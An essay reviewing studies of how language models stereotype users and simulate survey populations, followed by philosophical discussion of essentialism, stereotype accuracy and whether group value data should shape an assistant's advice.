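Wang and colleagues compared collections of answers, while Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, compared a model's answers with those of the particular person it was meant to serve. For 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, they had seven models answer 55 of the survey's questions under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile of six traits (age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status), or with a conversation in which such details came up.

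The alignment score here is the correlation between a user's 55 answers and the model's, averaged over users. A model can score fairly well just by giving high or low numbers where most people do. GPT-5.1 scored 0.584 with no information about the user and 0.613 with the profile.

Zhong and colleagues then asked whether this gain came at the expense of individuality. They counted the users for whom

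d(m, c) < d(h, c),

where h is the user's own list of answers, m is the model's list for that user, and d is the distance between two lists. The centre c is the median human answer to each question in the user's group, such as her age group. With the profile, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the centre than the user's own answers were for 80.8% of users, averaged over the six traits. The table shows this rate together with the two ratios defined earlier.

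| Model | Alignment, no profile → profile | Users pulled toward the centre | Spread within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 → 0.617 | 83.2% | 0.565 | 1.457 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 → 0.613 | 80.8% | 0.554 | 0.951 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 → 0.606 | 79.8% | 0.573 | 1.399 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 → 0.550 | 69.4% | 0.485 | 1.397 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 → 0.614 | 66.9% | 1.037 | 1.770 |
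| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 → 0.605 | 55.3% | 0.749 | 1.033 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 → 0.494 | 28.0% | 0.581 | 0.521 |

GPT-5.1 removed almost half of the spread within groups but kept the distance between groups about right. QwQ-32B preserved the spread but exaggerated the differences between groups by 77%. A single stereotyping score would not have shown that the two models fail in different ways.

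### What the rate can and cannot show

Zhong and colleagues compare the rate with a human baseline of about 50%, which they got by replacing the model's answers with those of another real member of the user's group. The baseline has to be near 50% because either of two people from the same group is equally likely to be closer to the centre. A model that answered like a random other member of the group would therefore also score about 50%, but it would serve the user poorly.

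Some extreme cases show what else the rate can mean.

| What the model gives each user | Rate | How well it fits the user |
|---|---|---|
| The group's centre | Near 100% | As well as a guess from the label can |
| The answers of a random group member | About 50% | Worse, on average |
| The user's own answers | 0% | Perfectly |
| Answers that are far from everyone's | Near 0% | Very badly |

A low rate is therefore good only if the answers also fit the user. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate, 28%, but the profile slightly worsened its alignment score. Zhong and colleagues attribute the low rate to noise. However, the model's answers varied less within groups than people's did, so it may instead have been consistently wrong. By another of their measures, its answers were on average closer to the centre than users' own answers, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 28%.

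The rate can also make mild compression look severe. Suppose answers to the 55 questions follow independent bell curves around the centre, and the model's answers have 20% less variance than people's. The model's answers would then be closer to the centre than the user's own for about 79% of users, because the small differences add up across questions. GPT-5.1's spread ratio shows that it compressed answers much more than that, which the rate alone would not have shown.

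Zhong and colleagues conclude that the profiles produced stereotyping rather than personalisation. They confirmed that the pull was toward users' actual groups by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times. For five of the models, including GPT-5.1, the real labels gave significantly higher rates than the shuffled ones on all six traits. But when a model is given only six traits, its most accurate prediction is near the centre. Those five models also had better alignment scores, so their high rates may partly reflect good forecasting from limited information. Qwen2.5-7B is a clearer failure, because the profile pulled its answers toward the centre and made them less accurate.

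Whether a model stereotypes in the full sense depends on how it uses evidence about the individual. Zhong and colleagues ran a small test by adding statements about each user's real values, such as "this user is skeptical of government", to GPT-5.1's user profile. The rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%, although one would hope for it to fall. The researchers call this result preliminary, and without alignment scores for the same test, it is unclear whether the statements made the answers better or worse.

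Replacing the profile with a conversation had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-5.1's rate to 32.4%. Its answers became less typical of the group, which Zhong and colleagues interpret as a partial reversal of stereotyping. But the answers did not become more like the user's. The model's alignment score also fell, to 0.539 after conversations about careers and 0.574 after conversations about investments, both below the 0.584 it scored with no information.

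This is not very surprising, because someone who asks which Excel certificate will raise her pay reveals little about her views on religion or elections. The instructions also differed. When given a conversation, the model had to answer as if it were the user, but when given a profile, it had to tailor its response to the user. In a check with 80 real conversations, three of four models moved away from the group's centre, but the check did not measure whether they moved toward the person.

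### Comparing whole respondents

A better measure would separate a model whose personas are all typical from one whose personas resemble nobody. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed one that treats all of a person's answers as a single point. Six models answered 100 questions from the World Values Survey and 100 from the American National Election Studies as Americans with up to eight stated traits. For each real person, the researchers found the most similar generated person, and for each generated person the most similar real one. They then calculated two ratios:

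coverage gap = d₉₅(real → generated) / d₉₅(real → other real)

off-support ratio = d₉₅(generated → real) / d₉₅(real → other real)

Here d₉₅ is the distance within which 95% of people have their nearest match. A coverage gap above 1 means some real people have no close counterpart among the generated people. An off-support ratio above 1 means some generated people are unlike any real person. If the coverage gap is above 1 and the off-support ratio is below 1, the generated people cluster around typical profiles.

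| Source of answers | World Values Survey: gap | World Values Survey: off-support | Election survey: gap | Election survey: off-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 0.722 | 1.277 | 0.853 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 0.994 | 1.370 | 1.173 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real shares | 1.158 | 0.989 | 1.250 | 1.078 |
| Real shares plus correlations between pairs of questions | 1.041 | 0.946 | 1.091 | 0.976 |
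| A second sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.002 |

Llama and GPT-5.4-nano have almost the same coverage gap on the World Values Survey, but Llama's personas are much more typical. On the election survey, some of GPT-5.4-nano's personas gave combinations of answers that were not close to any real respondent's.

All six models did worse than a procedure that draws each answer separately, ignoring which answers go together. Adjusting the models' answers to match the human percentages on every question reduced the gap, but only to between 1.13 and 1.23. A model can therefore get the right percentages on every question and still fail to reproduce a population.

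The statistical procedures had an advantage because they used answers from the same people the researchers tested them on. They show what is achievable with survey data but could not replace a survey. Two larger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about as well on the election survey as separate draws, but their personas were more typical than those of the smaller models. Including all of a persona's earlier answers in the prompt, instead of at most three, narrowed the gap for every model.

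### Which groups differ, and by how much

In the study by Zhong and colleagues, profiles led four of the seven models to exaggerate the distance between groups by about 40% or more. That figure is an average, so it does not show whether a model puts the largest differences between the right groups. Suppose three pairs of groups really differ by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model makes them differ by 4, 3 and 2. The model's average distance is 1.5 times the real one, but it ranks the pairs in reverse order.

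Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether groups that differ more in reality also differ more when models simulate them. They used data on Americans' political opinions, on moral dilemmas and on how much people like the look of websites. They found pairs of groups that differed strongly, with each group defined by up to four traits, and had models answer as members of each. They then correlated the distances between the real groups with the distances between the simulated ones. A faithful simulation should give a strong positive correlation, but the results ranged from −0.37 (GPT-4o on websites) to 0.30 (a small Qwen model on political opinions). They conclude that models often give similar answers for groups with very different views.

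The choice of pairs weakens this conclusion. If all the pairs differ strongly, the differences vary little in size, so the correlation could be weak even if the model keeps every pair well apart. The largest gaps among many small groups are also partly due to chance. The results are good evidence that these models do not reliably rank the differences by size, but weaker evidence that they erase them.

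*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found a similar limit when models stood in for people who judged the accuracy of political headlines. The models could reproduce whether an effect existed and its direction, but not necessarily its size or how strongly it varied across groups. A developer would need to know that variation to predict whether one community will react worse to a message than another.

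### Demeaning and exoticising content

Someone has to read the text to find out whether it is demeaning. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with human-written responses, using close reading, word analysis and a framework for assessing creativity. The models overemphasized racial markers and overused culturally coded language. Their personas were elaborately worded but gave only a thin account of a person's life. The researchers call this "algorithmic othering", in which minority identities become highly visible but less authentic.

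The tone was often positive, which can hide the problem. An automatic test for hostile or negative language would probably not flag a persona described only by her resilience and her grandmother's recipes. Similarly, participants in *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) found ten AI-generated personas clearer, more informative and more consistent than ten written by people with little experience of writing personas, but also more positive and more stereotypical.

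*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) studied the content of stereotypes by comparing how five open models and 193 people rated 50 groups, each defined by a combination of traits. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively.

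The average distance between the models' ratings and people's was 1.5 to 2 times the researchers' baseline for ordinary variation among people's ratings. The accuracy of all five models also differed too much between groups to meet a "four-fifths" standard of equal treatment, whether the researchers compared groups by race, disability, nationality, language or social class.

The human ratings are not a neutral standard, though, because people may soften their opinions of marginalised groups when they know researchers will read them. If so, some of the models' harshness would reflect views the raters held back. The result still matters to a researcher who wants to replace the raters with a model, because the model would give different answers.

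Close reading is slow, so a developer may want a model to find stereotypes automatically. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this for the United States, the Netherlands and China. Each of the 728 statements they used contained a stereotype that people recognise in some parts of the world but not necessarily in others, and the model had to decide whether people in a given country would recognise it.

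All four models answered yes far too often. With English prompts about the United States, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 13% of the stereotypes that are not recognised there, and the best model, Mistral-7B, rejected 20.5%. Prompts in Dutch or Chinese often improved the results, even for questions about the United States. The researchers read some of the explanations and found that answers to English prompts were often generic and ignored the country.

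This test measured detection, so it does not show that the same models write stereotypical personas. But a developer who uses such a model as a judge could get a high count of "American stereotypes" that Americans would not recognise. The task was also harder than most because every statement was a stereotype somewhere.

### When the format changes the score

All of these measures assume that a model's answers reflect something stable about the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked 180 survey questions and varied only whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or the option's wording.

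These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who tested a model with one format might therefore conclude that it leans toward one country's values, while another who reversed the options could reach a different conclusion.

The models were also unstable when they compared job applicants' cover letters. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell had GPT-4o rewrite letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models to rate one version against the other. Asking for reasons first shifted the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

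The most striking example concerns an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When the model had to choose between lives in two countries, its choices produced a ranking. When it could also answer "no preference", it did so in every comparison, and all 11 countries came out equal. The model may still have a slight leaning that appears only when it has to choose. Reporting the results from either format alone would have given a very incomplete picture.

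This objection most weakens scores for the average. If reversing the options raises a model's answers for Taiwan and Mongolia by the same amount, the distance between the two stays the same. But the amounts may differ, especially when one group's answers are already near the end of the scale. Zhong and colleagues found that the ranking of their seven models did not change when they used different subsets of the questions. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on a lucky choice of questions, but it could still depend on the prompt's wording.

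Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell still see some value in such tests. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, as many social scientists do, and that others check whether the results hold when the method changes. For the question about ill parents, a developer could commit to a set of wordings, ask each with the options in both orders and with and without a neutral answer, and publish the full range of scores. If that range is wider than the real difference between Taiwan and Mongolia, the test cannot show which of the two the model resembles.

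To interpret a model's score, the developer also needs baselines. Useful ones are the group's centre, a randomly chosen member and a second sample of real people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports separate results for individuals, whole populations and subgroups, since a single overall score can hide a failure in any of them. It also resamples the same respondents 500 times for the model and the baseline, to check whether one's lead over the other could be due to chance.

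To test for stereotyping, the developer also has to give the model evidence that a particular user differs from her group, such as her parents' agreement to her move abroad, and check whether the advice changes. Most of these studies leave out this step. Taiwanese readers could then compare the model's explanations with ones written by Taiwanese people, without knowing which are which.

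## Essentialism and what is wrong with stereotyping

To test whether a model flattens a group, a researcher first has to choose the group, usually from a survey's list of countries or traits. Some sociologists and anthropologists object to this step because they think that treating a nation or an ethnic category as a unit with its own values misdescribes the people in it, even if the averages are accurate. If they are right, better data would not be enough to fix a norm base, because the mistake would be having entries about groups at all.

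### Who speaks for "the Hungarians"?

In *Ethnicity without groups*, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker (2003) criticises "groupism", his term for the habit of treating ethnic groups, nations and races as bounded, internally uniform units that have interests and act on them. He distinguishes categories from groups. "Hungarian" is a category, a label that people apply to themselves and others. A group in his sense needs more, including members who interact, feel solidarity and can act together. A category can become a group for a while, and he thinks researchers should explain when that happens instead of assuming that it has.

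His main case is Cluj, a Romanian city with a large Hungarian minority, where politicians spent the 1990s fighting over flags, street signs and statues. The party that claimed to speak for the Hungarians demanded a separate Hungarian university, but in a sociologist's survey of Hungarian students in the city, the most popular option was a self-governing Hungarian-language system within the existing university. Hungarians seemed to vote for the party as a bloc, although most knew its programme only vaguely. A developer who wrote "Hungarians in Romania want their own university" could therefore cite the party's programme and the election results and still be wrong about the students most affected.

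Solidarity can also come and go quickly. In Târgu Mureş, another Transylvanian city, a dispute over a school and the local government grew into two days of street fighting in 1990 that killed at least six people. Brubaker thinks the two categories did become groups in the days before the violence, and that this solidarity faded as life returned to normal. A description of the city that was accurate that week would soon have been out of date.

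Ethnicity is still real. Cluj has state schools that teach in Hungarian, and they influence whom children meet, befriend and marry. A Hungarian social world can therefore last without strong nationalist feeling. "Most children who identify as Hungarian attend Hungarian-language schools" is useful to a newcomer and does not attribute a common will to anyone. The same is true of "75% of respondents in Taiwan agree", but shortening it to "Taiwan believes" introduces groupism.

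Brubaker also argues that leaders who speak of a unified group can help to create one. A chatbot that tells millions of users what their group values might have a similar effect. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require following users for a long time.

### Values or tools

Even if most members of a group share a value, it may explain little of what they do. Swidler (1986), in *Culture in Action*, argues this using the American debate about the "culture of poverty". Some writers thought poor children failed to take opportunities later in life because they had absorbed different values early on. But in repeated surveys, lower-class young people said they valued education and intended to go to college. They lived differently from the middle class even though they wanted much the same things.

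Swidler attributes this to what people know how to do. A middle-class career takes a certain style, informal know-how and a sense of how one is doing, which someone from a poor neighbourhood may never have had the chance to learn. A young man asked why he does not pursue one might answer "Who, me?" rather than "I don't want that life". She therefore describes culture as a "tool kit" of habits, skills, stories and rituals that people use to build "strategies of action", general ways of organising a life such as depending on relatives or selling one's skills in a market.

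The tools in a cultural tool kit can conflict, as proverbs often do. The eldest child with a job offer abroad has probably learned more from her family than a duty to obey or break. She may know how other families divide care among siblings, how much money a child abroad is expected to send, and which uncle to talk to first. A description of these options would help her whether she stays or goes, while the survey figure mainly indicates how many people might disapprove.

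This view fails to explain why someone picks one tool when several would do, and values are an obvious part of the answer. Swidler accepts that explicit beliefs directly govern what people do in "unsettled" periods, when they are learning a new way of life. Members of a religious cult, for example, may share their property or dissolve their marriages because their doctrine requires it. She also notes that the same religion can be an ideology for some people and a tradition for others. A list of its doctrines might therefore help a chatbot predict a recent convert's behaviour well but be of very little use for someone who grew up with the religion, though both would give the same answer when asked their religion.

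### Writing against culture

In *Escribir contra la cultura* (2012), the Spanish translation of a 1991 essay, the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod argues that the idea of culture has taken over some of the functions of the idea of race. It has the advantage of making differences between peoples look less innate, because people learn culture and can change it. In practice, though, writers often treat cultural differences as almost as rigid as racial ones. Praise does not solve this problem, because people who answer Western contempt by calling India more spiritual than the West keep the same division and only reverse the ranking.

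Much of her criticism is about the ordinary general sentences anthropologists write, such as her mock example, "The Bongo-Bongo are polygamous". These sentences leave out people's arguments, doubts and changing circumstances, which makes the group look uniform and timeless. She proposes writing "ethnographies of the particular" instead. For polygamy, this would mean describing how one man and his three wives live with the arrangement and what they disagree about. The family she has in mind belongs to a Bedouin community in Egypt that she had known for a decade.

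In her fieldwork, she also found two ways of talking about personal relationships among the Bedouin. One stressed honour and modesty, while the other, which people expressed in poetry, was about vulnerability and attachment. The same individuals used both, depending on the context, and within-group variance does not capture this. An interviewer who asked each person once would probably record only the view that suited the interview, and a model trained on those answers would miss the other.

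The philosopher Uma Narayan examines how some practices come to count as a culture's essence. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, first published in 1998, she discusses female genital cutting in Sierra Leone, which used to follow long initiation rites and training. People gave up nearly all of these because they no longer had the time or money, but kept the cutting in the name of preserving tradition. The tradition had already changed a great deal, and people had chosen which part of it to defend.

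Narayan argues that essentialist pictures of culture hide choices like this, and that some forms of cultural relativism accept the same pictures. Someone who defends a practice because "it is their culture" may only be siding with the members who won an argument about it. People who build a norm base can make this mistake without hostile intent if they list a practice as traditional but don't record when it took its present form or who objects to it.

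### The case for keeping the concept

In *Writing for Culture* (1999), Christoph Brumann argues that the critics found faults in some uses of the concept of culture, but that these are not a reason to drop it. People never share habits and ideas perfectly, but these do not vary at random either. He uses "culture" for the clusters of common concepts, emotions and practices that arise when people interact regularly. He also insists that culture is not the same as ethnicity or identity. Two neighbours in Cluj could identify with different nations and still have much of their culture in common.

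Earlier anthropologists may not have been as naive as the critics suggest. Risjord writes in *Models of Culture* that the view of cultures as uniform, self-contained systems was influential by the mid-twentieth century. Some of its supporters explained people's behaviour by rules they had inferred from that same behaviour. But in 1937 the American anthropologist Robert Lowie already called any single culture an artificial unit and pointed out that traditions vary "from village to village, even from family to family". *Two or three things that I know about culture* (Sahlins, 1999) also defends Lowie's generation against its critics.

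A calculation supports Brumann. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size follow each of 100 unrelated practices. For any one practice, group membership accounts for only 4% of the variance. But members of the first group follow 60 of the practices on average and members of the second follow 40, with a standard deviation of 4.9 in both groups. Sorting people by whether they follow more or fewer than 50 practices puts about 98% of them in the correct group. The clusters are therefore real, although no single practice defines either one. Actual practices are related to each other, so the sorting would be less accurate.

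This doesn't help a chatbot much, because it means inferring the group from many practices. A chatbot that knows only a user's group and must guess whether she follows a particular practice will be wrong 40% of the time. So even if the critics are wrong about whether shared patterns exist, they can still be right to distrust what people infer from them about individuals.

Refusing to generalise also has drawbacks. *Against the West?* describes an objection by the anthropologist Matti Bunzl, who compares Abu-Lughod's approach to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers make a map as large as the empire it shows, which is perfectly accurate but useless to a traveller. Bunzl wants a "middle ground" of generalisation. Abu-Lughod might not object to all of this, since she hoped that ethnographies of the particular would complement other kinds of research, not replace them. A newcomer who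 wants to know when to open a gift in a German office needs a general answer, preferably one that mentions how much the custom varies.

### How wording suggests an essence

A description can avoid essentialist statements by reporting survey percentages, which don't explain why members of a group are alike. Readers may still infer that the members share an underlying nature, and the wording can make this more likely.

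Much of the research on this concerns generics, sentences such as "Tigers have stripes" that generalise about a kind without giving a quantity. People accept "Ducks lay eggs" although male ducks do not, and "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although very few do. It is therefore hard to say what share of a country's people would have to disagree before "People in X value Y" became false.

In *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism* (2012), Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek tested how generics affect beliefs about people. They used an illustrated book to introduce four-year-olds and adults to a made-up group called Zarpies. Each page showed one Zarpie with some characteristic. The Zarpies differed in race, ethnicity, age and sex, so the pictures did not suggest a natural kind of person. Some participants heard the characteristics described in generics ("Zarpies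 are scared of ladybugs"), while others heard them described in sentences about individuals ("This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs").

The researchers then asked questions designed to reveal essentialist beliefs. Some were about inheritance, such as whether a baby born to a Zarpie mother but raised by other people would grow up to have Zarpie characteristics. Both children and adults gave more essentialist answers after hearing generics. Since the pictures and characteristics were the same, the wording must have made the difference.

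Another experiment tested the reverse effect. The researchers led some parents to believe that Zarpies were a distinct kind of people, then had them talk through a picture book with their children. These parents used more generics than parents who had not been led to believe this. Essentialist beliefs could therefore spread from parents to children without anyone stating them outright.

These experiments are good evidence about unfamiliar groups but weaker evidence about Taiwan or Germany, because readers already know something about real countries and may have met people from them. The kind of trait described also matters. In *Generics Designate Kinds but Not Always Essences* (2019), Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil found that generics about biological traits led adults to essentialise a group, while generics about social traits led them to other kinds of explanation. Readers of "People in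 X value Y" may therefore attribute the value to upbringing instead of an inborn nature. But as Abu-Lughod points out, people can treat a learned culture as being as fixed as an inborn nature.

Unlike "People in X value Y", the sentence "62% of those surveyed in X in 2020 said Y" makes it clear that 38% did not say Y. The year suggests that the figure may have changed, and "said" indicates that people were answering a particular question. Rhodes and colleagues did not test survey sentences like this, so their results cannot show how much less essentialism such sentences would produce. In *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (2010), Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman found that people accept generics about made-up animals even when many of the animals lack the trait, but that people who hear the same generic without any figures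 assume nearly all the animals have it. A writer who knows the figure is 62% could therefore write "People in X value Y" in good faith, and readers could conclude that almost everyone does.

Putting percentages in a norm base may not be enough, because the user reads only the model's answer. If the model turns "62% said Y" into the generic "People in X value Y", the benefit is lost. People make a similar change in memory. Leslie and Gelman reported in *Quantified Statements Are Recalled as Generics* (2012) that both preschool children and adults tended to remember sentences with words like "most" as generics. This finding doesn't settle whether people would remember exact percentages more accurately.

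Essentialism can also affect how researchers interpret a model's answers. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists "essentializing identities" as one of the mistakes behind the idea that models can replace people in psychological studies. Another is treating a match between a model's answers and people's answers as an explanation. A researcher can easily make both mistakes at once. If a model given only a persona's nationality predicts the average answer well, the researcher might conclude that nationality makes people answer that way. But the prediction could be just as good if income, schooling or the state of public care services were responsible. The paper recommends using models as simulation tools and checking their output against human data. Such a check can show that an average is right, but it can't show why people answer as they do.

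### Right about the group, wrong about the user

Suppose an assistant has the Taiwanese survey figures, and the eldest child is one of the 13% who reject the duty to care for an ill parent. At first she mentions only that she is from Taiwan, and the assistant suggests ways to stay near her parents. She replies that she does not think children owe their parents this care, but the assistant repeats its advice. Its information about the group is accurate throughout, so any account of what is wrong with stereotyping has to identify a fault other than inaccuracy about the group.

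The psychologist Lee Jussim has long disputed the assumption that stereotypes are false. In *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* (2015), he, Jarret Crawford and Rachel Rubinstein argue that the accuracy of stereotypes is one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology. Researchers in this field usually count a belief about a percentage as accurate if it is within 10 points of the true figure. By that standard, someone who thought that 70% of Taiwanese people accept the duty would be accurate.

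The evidence is much less favourable for beliefs about national character, which are closest to what a norm base contains. *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (Antonio Terracciano and colleagues, 2005) found that people's beliefs about the typical member of their culture did not match average personality scores. However, the scores may be misleading, because people may rate themselves against their neighbours. Steven Heine, Emma Buchtel and Ara Norenzayan found in 2008 that national reputations for conscientiousness matched behaviour, such as the accuracy of public clocks, better than self-ratings did.

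Jussim's position also has clear implications for individuals, because a guess based on an accurate group figure should change as evidence about the person comes in. Take the 75% who accept the duty and the 25% who do not, counting the undecided among the latter. Suppose that instead of stating her view, the user had written that she and her parents had agreed on the move. Assume that 10% of those who accept the duty would write this, and 60% of the others. The probability that she accepts the duty is then

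(0.75 × 0.10) / (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.60) = 1/3.

The same accurate figure now supports the opposite guess. In the original case she has stated her view outright, so the assistant should give the survey almost no weight. By Jussim's standard, its opening advice rests on a reasonable guess, but repeating that advice is an error of reasoning.

However, the accuracy of a stereotype doesn't settle whether it is right to act on it. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. If most of the Black men in the building were staff, her guess was likely to be right. It was still insulting, and she could have avoided the insult by looking for someone in uniform or asking. An assistant giving its opening advice is in a similar position, because it could ask the user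 what she thinks she owes her parents, which would take her a few seconds to answer.

The philosopher Lawrence Blum thinks falsehood is a necessary part of what is wrong with stereotypes. In *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004), he defines them as false or misleading generalisations held in a way that makes them largely resistant to counter-evidence. He thinks they distort how we see others by hiding the differences within a group and keeping us from seeing its members as individuals. Brubaker found an example of this resistance to evidence in Cluj, where even liberal Hungarians would describe someone as "Romanian, but quite all right". The speaker admits an exception but keeps the general belief about Romanians.

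Blum's account explains much of what is wrong with the assistant's repeated advice. The assistant has evidence about this woman but keeps treating her as a typical member of her group. The survey figure is harder for the account to handle, because it is true and so is not a stereotype by Blum's definition. He could reply that the assistant is relying instead on the misleading generalisation "Taiwanese people believe children must stay". That is plausible if the assistant's answers never allow for exceptions. If they do, and the assistant just gives this user bad advice, his definition does not cover the case, though his complaint about ignoring individuality still seems to apply.

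Erin Beeghly argues that this complaint does not fully explain why stereotyping is wrong either. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018) examines the theory that stereotyping is wrong if and only if it fails to treat people as individuals, and concludes that the theory is false however one interprets it. For example, a doctor who offers a screening test to everyone over 50 is relying on a generalisation about age, and few patients would feel wronged. Beeghly proposes instead that stereotyping can be wrong for different reasons in different cases, with no single wrong common to all of them.

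Beeghly's view fits the assistant best, because its two pieces of advice go wrong in different ways. The opening advice rests on a fair guess, but the stakes are high and the assistant could easily have asked. The repeated advice disregards what the user has said about her own values, which she knows far better than anyone could infer from a survey. The drawback of Beeghly's approach is that it gives a developer no single test to run. Someone has to check separately whether the assistant's guesses have good support, whether it responds to new evidence, whether its language demeans people and who is harmed by its mistakes.

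If stereotyping is wrong because it is disrespectful, it is harder to say where the fault lies when no person is doing the stereotyping. The woman who gave Franklin her coat check had an attitude toward him that he could resent. If a language model has no attitudes, it cannot be disrespectful. The developer still could be, having chosen to give the assistant a description of the group, and could have checked whether the assistant takes a user's disagreement into account.

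## From what a group values to what an AI should do

Even if the figures are accurate, the disagreement is on record, and the assistant responds to what each user writes, the developer still has to decide what the assistant should do with the figures. Suppose a religious association offers its members an assistant built on a commercial model, and the prompt includes a survey in which 80% of members disapprove of marrying outside the faith. A 26-year-old member writes that she is engaged to someone outside the faith and asks how to tell her parents. The assistant could help her prepare for the conversation or try to talk her out of the marriage.

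The survey cannot settle this. David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Getting from "80% of members disapprove" to "the assistant should discourage her" requires another premise, such as "an assistant should advise people to do what most of their group approves of". A second survey could not supply that premise, because even if every member endorsed it, that would only be another fact about what members approve of.

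### Relativism does not close the gap

Descriptive relativism is the claim that groups differ in their basic moral views. Surveys can test this claim, and they support it more strongly for views on sexuality than for views on the importance of family. Normative relativism is the claim that people ought to follow the standards of their own group, or at least that nobody ought to judge them by other standards. If normative relativism were true, the association's assistant would have a reason to side with the 80%.

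Even if groups hold different moral values, it does not follow that each group is right about its own. Groups also disagree about whether vaccines work, and that does not make each of them right. A relativist can reply that medicine has facts that do not depend on what people believe, while morality has none. That may be correct, but it needs a philosophical defence, which survey answers cannot provide.

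In *Morality* (1972), the philosopher Bernard Williams found a contradiction in a popular form of relativism, which he called "the anthropologist's heresy". It claims that "right" can only mean "right for a given society" and concludes that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another's values. That conclusion is meant to apply to everyone, so it uses "wrong" in a sense that the first claim ruled out. More careful versions of relativism avoid this contradiction. David Wong argues in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that several moralities can be true, but that human nature and the purposes of morality limit which ones qualify. Even on his view, a community's approval is not enough to make its rules correct.

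Normative relativism is also hard to apply to the engaged woman's case, because she belongs both to the association and to a country where most people may see nothing wrong with her engagement. Someone must first decide which group's values count. If the association's do, she is wrong by definition. By the same reasoning, every reformer who disagreed with most of a community was wrong until the majority changed its mind.

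### Premises that could justify using the description

The developer may not need relativism, because more modest premises could also connect the survey to the advice. The easiest to defend is that the survey is useful to the woman. Knowing that most members disapprove will better prepare her for the possibility that her parents may disapprove too and that some relatives may refuse to come to the wedding. This justifies mentioning the survey, but only as a forecast. How she should respond to the disapproval depends on what she wants, and anything she knows about her own parents is a better guide to their reaction than a figure about members in general.

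Respect for a user's choices can justify more. If she asks what her faith expects of her, she is asking for advice by the group's standards, and the assistant should give it. Joining the association is not such a request, because people join for the music or the school, or because their parents did. Once she has said she is engaged, respect for her choices is a reason not to press the majority's view on her.

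Another possible premise is that an AI should treat groups fairly. The default replies that Zhang and colleagues tested were mostly secular, at least in English. A religious user who gets worse advice for this reason has a legitimate complaint, and a description of her community's values could help improve that advice. But the engaged woman is also a member of her group, and an assistant that serves the 80% well and lectures everyone else replaces unfairness between groups with unfairness within one.

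Democratic authority looks more promising for the majority, since majorities do make binding decisions. But they normally do so through a procedure in which people know what they are deciding, everyone entitled to vote can do so, and a later vote can reverse the result. The survey's respondents only told an interviewer what they thought, and some may disapprove of such marriages but still think the couple should decide. If the association did hold a vote, it would have a good claim to settle shared matters, such as which languages the assistant supports, but it is much harder to see why it should settle whom an adult member marries.

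### Minorities within the group

The 80% figure also doesn't show who disagrees. Suppose young women make up 15% of the members and only 45% of them disapprove of marrying out. If 86% of everyone else disapproves, the overall figure is still about 80%. The assistant would then give young women advice based on a view that most of them don't share, on a matter that affects them more than it affects most other members.

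Susan Moller Okin made this kind of problem famous in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* She argued that many of a group's customs concern marriage, sex and the home, so a state that protects those customs often protects men's power over women. One of her examples is France, which in the 1980s quietly let immigrant men bring more than one wife into the country. Reporters eventually interviewed the wives and learned that they had barely tolerated polygamy in Africa and found it unbearable in France. Okin concluded that women must take part in negotiations over group rights, especially young women, because she thought older women were often drawn into enforcing the rules.

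Azizah al-Hibri, a legal scholar, replied that Okin was judging religions from outside and knew too little about them. This objection also matters for chatbots, because an assistant that assumed every religious woman wanted to escape her community would be stereotyping her too.

Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) offers a way to support a group without siding with its majority against dissenters. He distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, from internal restrictions, which limit what its own members may do or question. He thinks liberals can accept some external protections, such as language rights and reserved land, where they make groups more equal, but he rejects internal restrictions on members' basic freedoms. The association could therefore reasonably tell the assistant to answer in the community's language, know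 its holidays and not treat its beliefs as odd. Telling it to discourage members from marrying outside the community would be an internal restriction.

Some rules both protect a group from outsiders and restrict its own members. Kymlicka notes that reserved land can protect an indigenous people from outside buyers, but it also stops individual members from selling or mortgaging their plots. An association that fears dying out could similarly defend its instruction on marriage as protection against absorption by the majority. But the woman would bear the burden of that protection, and marriage matters far more to most people than the right to mortgage land.

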